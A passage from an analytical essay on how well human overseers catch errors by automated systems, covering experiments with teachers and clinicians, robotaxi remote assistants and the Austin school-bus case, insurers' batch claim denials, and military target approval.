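People may also defer to a wrong answer simply because a person or machine has already given it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had.

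The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they did not have to look for mistakes. They then gave the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

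| Version | Remaining error when a colleague gave the mark | Remaining error when an algorithm gave the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

On average, about half of a three-point error remained in the harsh version and more than half in the lenient one. These averages don't show how many teachers caught the error, because some may have corrected it completely while others left the 5 unchanged.

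The algorithm's label made a difference only when the mark was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the small difference between the labels could have been due to chance.

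Most of the remaining error therefore has nothing to do with the AI, because it also appeared when a colleague had given the mark. Some teachers were probably anchoring on the 5, adjusting it instead of marking the work afresh. Others may have wanted to give a weak student some credit for effort. Every group saw a mark, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. If anchoring is the main one, replacing the AI with a junior colleague would not make the reviewer's job much easier.

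Goulas and colleagues also found signs that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred more to the algorithm's harsh marks, though the differences between groups were uncertain. An agency that picks reviewers for their ease with technology may not get the most sceptical ones. Goulas and colleagues explain the deference by how competent and responsible the teachers thought the algorithm was. But they asked about this after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may have been justifying those marks.

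### What makes errors easier to catch

There is no single rate at which people catch AI errors. Even among doctors reading scans and recordings, the results range widely.

| Task | Reviewers | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs on which reviewers still got the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 40 clinicians | 9% | 67% |
| Heart sounds, last ten recordings | 48 physicians and medical students | 100% | 58% |
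| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | From a group of 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | From the same group | 30% | 46% |

The mammogram figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting which category on a standard scale each image belonged to, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced readers categorised correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped a good deal, as it did with the knee scans, but even very experienced readers miscategorised most of the images for which the suggestion was wrong.

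Reviewers are also more likely to catch larger errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four. An experimenter can therefore make reviewers look vigilant or careless by choosing the size of the planted errors. A large error may do more harm than a small one, but a small one can still cost a claimant money every week.

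Reviewers need information besides the AI's answer. The knee clinicians had the patient's history and examination results, while the heart-sound participants had little more than the recording and the patient's age group and sex. But extra evidence helps only if the reviewer uses it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. The agent's output sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

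The effect of time was less clear. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, but still overrode only 58% of the errors at the end. In the knee study, non-specialists cut their average reading time from 16 seconds to 9 with the AI's help, while specialists' times barely changed. The non-specialists were also misled most often, but haste may not be the cause, since they knew less to begin with.

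*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading long records of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so judging it by speed and user satisfaction would overstate how well it worked.

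Feedback might have helped in the heart-sound trial, where participants did not learn after each recording whether they had been right. If they had learned the correct diagnosis each time, ten consecutive AI errors would have been hard to overlook. The knee clinicians did not receive a diagnosis after each scan either, but they saw examples of the AI's errors beforehand and its confidence in each case. These warnings had limited effect. The AI misled clinicians most often when its confidence was low, although the researchers had told them to be careful in those cases.

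The knee researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis in cases where it was more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated from their existing data that hiding it on 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced misleading events from 132 to 77 but also prevented 27 useful corrections. Clinicians' total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding advice helps when the person is more accurate than the AI, but showing all of it is better when the AI is more accurate. Nobody in either study worked with the advice hidden.

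This matters for the benefits agency, whose software refers only doubtful cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI's answer was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a good guide to where it needed help. Seeing the AI's suggestions made people considerably more accurate on the questions it had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong. There, people adopted the wrong answer more often than not, which made their help less useful.

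### From the laboratory to the job

Reviewers could catch fewer errors in practice than the experiments suggest. Laboratory reviewers know that researchers are watching them, and many suspect that some outputs are wrong. Errors are also far more common in experiments than in most deployed systems, where a reviewer who has seen 2,000 correct outputs in a row may not be looking for an error in the next one. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in practice, and warn that long reliance on an accurate system may increase reviewers' trust in it and erode the skills they need to check it.

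Other features of the experiments could make people look worse at catching errors than they are. A physician can normally examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A teacher whose mark affects a real student's future has more reason to be careful than someone completing a seven-minute survey for a 50-cent donation to charity. Some participants were also still in training, including all of Yan's and more than a third of those in the heart-sound trial. In the heart-sound trial, however, physicians' experience made no difference to the results. The AI in that trial also deteriorated in the same order for every participant, so participants may have done worse at the end partly because they were tired.

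The results are most useful for deciding how much of the expectation gap to count as deficient performance. The benefits reviewer caught 120 errors, 30 fewer than careful people would catch at the assumed rate of three in four. If careful people caught only two in three, as the knee clinicians did, the shortfall would be 13. If they caught 58%, the rate in the heart-sound trial, they would catch about 117, and the reviewer would have done slightly better than the standard. However, rates from medical tests may not apply to benefits files.

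The remaining misses reflect deficient standards if the agency could reduce them, and unreasonable expectations if it could not. If people checking benefits files respond like Yan's trainees, the agency could have them record a decision and a reason before showing them the software's answer. This would take some extra time, but failing to require it would be a deficient standard. If they respond like the physicians listening to heart sounds, the same rule would achieve little, and claimants would be wrong to expect more from a reviewer who is already trying.

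## Remote assistants for robotaxis

Researchers tell participants in an experiment what to check, but the public has to rely on what employers disclose about an overseer's duties. In early 2026, seven companies described the duties of their remote assistants in writing after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned them. These assistants advise driverless vehicles, usually without steering or braking them.

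### What happens when a car asks for help

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers a lorry driver can call for advice about an unexpected road closure. The staff offer context and suggestions, while the driving system stays in control of the truck.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how remote assistance works at the leading American robotaxi service. When the driving system meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed alone. Software passes the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified to answer that kind of question. The agent reviews the situation and enters an answer, which on average reaches the car within seconds of the request. The driving system uses or rejects the answer, and the agent returns to a pool until another vehicle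 sends a request.

The driving system keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. The agent therefore has less control than the benefits reviewer, whose flagged files can't proceed without a decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, an agent is not a gate if the car can proceed without an answer. The agent isn't much of a switch either, because Waymo's agents don't watch the cars and so can't notice when one needs to be stopped.

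Remote assistants' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and check what the system intends to do next. Motional's assistants see the surroundings through the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see the cabin. A Motional car typically stops and sends them a plan, and they can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, Motional may send someone to the car.

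The driving system normally makes the final decision. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the remote assistant doesn't answer or the connection fails, the vehicle should stop safely without help.

Tesla gives its remote assistants more control. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

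### What Markey expected and what he found

In his letters to the companies, Markey (2026) called remote assistants a "critical backup, keeping the public safe" when a vehicle cannot handle a situation on its own. He compared them to aircraft dispatchers, who share decisions about a flight with its captain. Waymo rejected the comparison because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while its agents assist a car for only seconds.

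The day after Markey sent the letters, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents worked in the Philippines. Congressman Carter (2026) then urged the transport secretary to investigate, describing the agents as "remote vehicle operators". Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* correctly reported that the agents do not control the cars, but described about 70 of them as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis". That is more than 40 cars per agent, and the agents do not continuously watch any of them.

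Senator Edward J. Markey's office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. The table combines the companies' letters with the delays they reported to his office. Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Most direct action staff can take | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
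| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path or direct the car to stop | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input that the system can override | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Suggest a path, or prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
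| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the system drives. May Mobility said that companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but that share could fall even if the total number of interactions rose.

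Waymo's staffing does not show how often its cars request help either. If each request took an agent ten seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer about 4.2 million a week. Waymo's cars were driving a little over 4 million miles a week, so that many agents could handle any rate from almost no requests to about one per mile.

Markey's office treats frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than advertised. That may be true, but a car that often requests help could also be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain. To judge how much protection remote assistants provide, outsiders would need to know how often the assistants give wrong answers and how often the cars act on them.

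About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo also requires them to have a clean driving record and good English, and trains them in local road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence cannot replace an American test, because the rules of the road differ. This objection matters for questions about traffic law, but matters little for questions such as whether a seat is dirty. Waymo reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States, but does not list in its letter which questions the agents abroad may answer.

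The report's concern about delays is weaker. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's overseas connection takes a tenth of a second longer than its domestic one. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers about 1.6 metres in that time, but if the agent takes five seconds to answer, it covers 78 metres. The agent's thinking time matters far more than the extra delay from Manila, and in many cases the car is stopped while it waits.

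### The stopped school bus

A preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required approaching drivers to stop. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, but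 there was no crash.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had made the agent's information out of date. Four weeks before Markey's report came out, the NTSB had reported that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using overseas staff. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the bus was apparently signalling both when the Waymo stopped for it and when the Waymo drove off.

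The NTSB has not explained why the agent said "No". The agent may have had a poor view, misread a good one or answered too quickly. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, which could create a role conflict between being careful and being fast. Nothing published so far shows that haste played a part in the agent's answer.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined an article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had not reached that conclusion. The agency was still investigating the cause, and the software was also under suspicion. Waymo had reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had finished signalling. Waymo attributed this to its driving system.

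Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025, two months before the Austin case. The NTSB has since looked into another passing in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents that it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

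NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and no public figure shows how many involved an agent, so it is unclear how much difference the agent made in January. Without the agent's answer, the Waymo might have waited for the bus or driven on anyway.

### Whether the car ignores bad advice

According to Markey's office, all seven companies gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this. Zoox promised that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made a narrower promise, saying that its system *can* reject suggestions and that it designed the system to refuse unsafe *paths*. In Austin, a Waymo car acted on guidance that conflicted with reality when it drove past a signalling school bus because someone said the signals were off. This contradicts the kind of promise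 Zoox made, but not what Waymo said about its own system.

The software may have accepted the answer because an answer is harder to check than a suggested path. A driving system can check a path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way, but it asks a question because its own evidence is ambiguous. If the lane beside the bus was clear, a test for obstacles would have found nothing wrong with driving on. The NTSB has not said why the software accepted the answer, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the safeguard works better against advice that would make the car hit something than against wrong answers to questions the car cannot settle alone.

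### Judging assistants by their own job

Waymo says it does not design requests for remote help to prevent collisions in real time. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake at once, because an answer that arrives seconds later is useless. A safety driver in a test car has to watch the road and take over, but 70 agents cannot do that for 3,000 vehicles. Critics sometimes judge remote assistants as if they were remote drivers. Expecting them to prevent sudden crashes is unreasonable in Porter's sense, at least for any service that hopes to operate without a driver for each car. Markey's office comes close to this expectation when it warns that every millisecond counts once a vehicle in sudden danger needs guidance.

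In *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, Miller (2026) says three people contacted him after the Senate hearing, satisfied that they had caught Waymo out. He argues that people should be able to talk about cooperation between humans and driverless cars as normal. Even Markey (2026), writing to NHTSA, accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important redundancy.

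Waymo's safety record supports the companies too. According to company figures in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. But those cars could call on remote assistants, so the figures don't measure how well they would do without them. The figures also don't count illegal passes that injure nobody.

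The companies' argument establishes what assistants should not have to prevent, but not how accurate they need to be. An assistant who cannot brake a car can still cause it to stop waiting by giving a wrong answer. The agent in Michigan had no duty to watch the road in Austin, but did have a duty to answer one question correctly while children were boarding the bus.

A passenger would have trouble learning all this from the companies' public statements. Waymo and Zoox have published explanations and videos of their remote staff at work, and Waymo states clearly in its letter that nobody drives its cars remotely. But the help-page line that Waymo "doesn't operate any of its cars remotely" leaves out the advice that remote staff give the cars. Motional told Markey that it "does not utilize" remote assistance operators, then described staff who do much the same work under the name Remote Vehicle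 Assistance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that part of the problem is how companies have presented the technology, and that they could earn more trust by being upfront about its limits.

Waymo also describes its agents' importance differently to different audiences. In February it told Markey that they had a limited, supporting role. In July it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists mainly software changes but also "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that enters such a zone. The two descriptions are compatible, since a supporting role can still matter for safety, but a passenger who knew only the first might not guess that remote staff were part of the remedy for a safety defect. In November, California barred Waymo's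 driverless cars from the state's motorways because they were still entering construction zones.

### Rules for remote staff

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA has set conditions for one company, Zoox, through an exemption that expressly permits it to use remote assistants and adds training and reporting requirements. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's use of remote assistants.

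NHTSA's plans focus on the vehicles. In July its head described a policy of guidance and enforcement while the agency writes performance requirements (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes these requirements as rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such rules could cover remote staff indirectly. If a rule requires cars to wait for school buses, a car that fails to wait breaks it, whether the mistake came from the software or a remote assistant.

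When Markey wrote to the companies in February, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States. Texas tightened its rules in June after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, which concern the companies more than the individual assistant.

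California has gone further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the background paper for a legislative hearing, adds that a 2024 law provides for a remote human operator who can immobilise a vehicle. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional told Markey that their assistants cannot brake a vehicle, although Motional's can direct one to stop.

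Police in California can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. If a car passed a school bus on a remote assistant's bad advice, the notice would go to the manufacturer, not the assistant.

The new rules will not show how often assistants help. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. The report must include what they tried first, which could include advice from an assistant. But if the advice gets the car moving again, the company doesn't have to report the case, even if the advice was wrong.

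## Insurance doctors, military approvers and users of AI agents

A Waymo can often drive on without waiting for a remote assistant's answer. Many other systems must wait for a person to approve their proposals, so in principle that person can stop any error. Health insurers, suppliers of military AI and developers of AI agents all cite this approver when people worry about mistakes. But an approver who sees little of the case, or has good reason not to refuse, may stop very few errors.

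### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found, using internal records and interviews with former staff, that the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

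A few doctors issued most of the denials. In the first two months of 2022, one medical director denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the first director would have spent about 40 hours on all 121,000.

Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Software compared the codes on a claim with this list. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials electronically in batches. Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they did not see patients' records, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

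Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons, so the medical director was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Cigna forbade its doctors to refuse to sign a denial, but a doctor who sees only that two codes don't match has little basis for refusing. The internal spreadsheet showed how many cases each doctor had handled, all of them denials according to former doctors, but not how often anyone declined to sign.

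The system's savings depended on this quick review. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to review the claims this way. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a conventional review had cost $200 per claim, Cigna would have lost money by denying these claims.

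Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would require many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. By Porter's test, it is unreasonable to expect doctors to perform a duty that costs more than it is worth. But an insurer that finds a proper review too expensive can pay the claim instead, as Cigna had previously done for the nerve test.

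### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in July that the media had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as software that matches codes, not as artificial intelligence or an algorithm. The label makes little difference to the medical director's job, since a person who signs what a program proposes can be as ineffective when the program is simple as when it is sophisticated.

Cigna says on a fact page that the process applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. A physician whose claim is denied can appeal or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and a physician in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the denied amount. Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process, and the denials are less than 1% of all its claims.

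These points limit the harm, but they don't describe the doctors' review. If the 94% figure held during the two months in question, the 300,000 denials would have been 6% of five million claims, and the software would have paid the other 4.7 million without a doctor. The 94% figure is therefore compatible with ProPublica's, but it doesn't show how doctors handled the remaining claims. Cigna writes that medical directors "review" these claims. It told ProPublica that the claim that they issued rejections without examining cases was incorrect, but repeatedly declined to answer further questions.

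Cigna's strongest defence is that the cases are simple. Cigna lists more than 200 diagnosis codes that justify a vitamin D test, and a claim with none of them fails the rule no matter how long a doctor reviews it. If the treating physician entered the wrong code, submitting a corrected claim solves the problem.

Van Terheyden's claim shows what such a rule can miss. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. But he could hardly have documented a deficiency before having the test for it. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had considered his records and presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, but repeated the mistake, so a longer review helps only if the reviewer may question the rule.

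In an internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For the rest, the medical director's signature was the only human check before they or their doctor bore the cost.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because Cigna had shown that it had not used PxDx to deny them coverage. Cigna's evidence was that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three.

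Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let other claims go forward because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. One of the remaining plaintiffs received a letter indicating that PxDx was involved, but says he learned about the practice from ProPublica. The judge noted the tension between these allegations, though both could be true if the letter named the process without explaining what the doctor did.

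By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was good enough. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

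### UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who became a critic of the industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end their coverage. The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

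The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the federal health insurance for older people. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those based on the insurance contract. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, which many members who read it would have found reassuring. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the question is whether UnitedHealth complied with that statement when it allegedly used AI.

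UnitedHealth denies breaking the promise. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors examines the patient's clinical information and decides. The company says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict. Its subsidiary Optum described the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what a patient may need, as reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

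If this is accurate, UnitedHealth's doctors had much more information than Cigna's. But nH Predict could still affect coverage without any doctor seeing its estimate. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the estimate to help schedule checks on whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though they remain responsible for the schedule. Suppose the program predicts that one patient will be ready to leave on day 14 and a very similar patient on day 21. If the coordinators schedule their checks accordingly, a doctor has the chance to end the first patient's coverage a week earlier than the second's. That doctor could judge the case independently without knowing that the estimate had affected its timing.

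Coordinators may also have had less freedom than their job description implies. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported from internal documents that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so managers presumably applied the target to averages over many patients. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. A coordinator could therefore lawfully approve another week of care but have a strong personal reason not to. Kahn and his colleagues described this role conflict, which is hard to detect from an organisation chart.

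The most quoted number in the case, a 90% error rate, comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of those who did won. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and roughly two reversals, with no information about the other 998. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. High reversal rates are common elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorisation, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials.

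According to the court's order, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using naviHealth and its program, nH Predict. But naviHealth had also taken over managing this care, with its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the program alone.

The court's March 2026 order should provide better evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and documents from the internal board that reviewed its use of AI. It does not have to disclose the source code.

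In its latest entry, the *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The other dates were also due to change. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to request a class action, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has not yet decided who or what ended Lokken's coverage.

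### California tells the doctor what to consider

Before California legislated on AI, it already allowed only a licensed physician or other professional competent in the relevant clinical issues to deny care as medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this rule. Cigna's medical directors are licensed physicians, so the dispute is about whether signing a batch of denials counts as making the decisions.

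California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor cannot do without opening the file. The Act specifies which information the reviewer must use, whereas European courts had to work out from general wording whether token involvement was enough.

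Software may still approve care by itself. This fits the law's purpose of protecting patients from wrongful denials, but it does not address treatment that an insurer should not have funded. The law sets no minimum time per case or standard of accuracy, so a clinician could skim everything on the list and reach the same wrong answer as the software.

Its reach is also limited. Most of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth failed because Medicare law overrides them, and the same may happen to claims by California patients with Medicare Advantage plans.

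### The human who makes the final decision

Patients who sue can at least obtain an insurer's records. Outsiders know far less about the people who approve military targets.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

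Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He was therefore describing how such systems are used in general, and his assurance is not evidence of how anyone approved this target.

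The children's deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are established, but the cause of the strike is not. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

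The officials and Palantir could both be right. Suppose a military database lists a building under a use it no longer has. The software could display that entry exactly as its designers intended, and an officer who trusted it because it came from an advanced system would still have relied on the system too much. Whether the software's maker shared the blame would depend on whether it should have made the age of the information more obvious. This example is hypothetical, since the public does not know what the approver in Minab saw.

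In all of these accounts, a human could have made the final decision. Outsiders learn from the assurance who decides, but not what that person knows, how long they have or whether they can realistically refuse. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is hardly more specific. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define what is appropriate for a given strike.

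The pace of the campaign does not by itself show that approval was hasty. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. Analysts may also have studied many of the targets before the war began.

But relying on earlier analysis is also risky, because the facts can change after the analyst finishes. If outdated intelligence caused the strike, giving the final approver another hour with the same file might not have saved anyone. The approver would have needed a recent image or a call to somebody who knew the area.

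The reported warnings could matter even more. If someone raised doubts about the target and the approver never heard them, the failure was in how the military passed on information. If the approver heard them and went ahead, it looks more like deficient performance, unless orders or deadlines left no real choice. Only the Pentagon can clear this up. Until it does, the public learns little more than whom to blame from the statement that "a human made the decision."

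### When the user becomes the overseer

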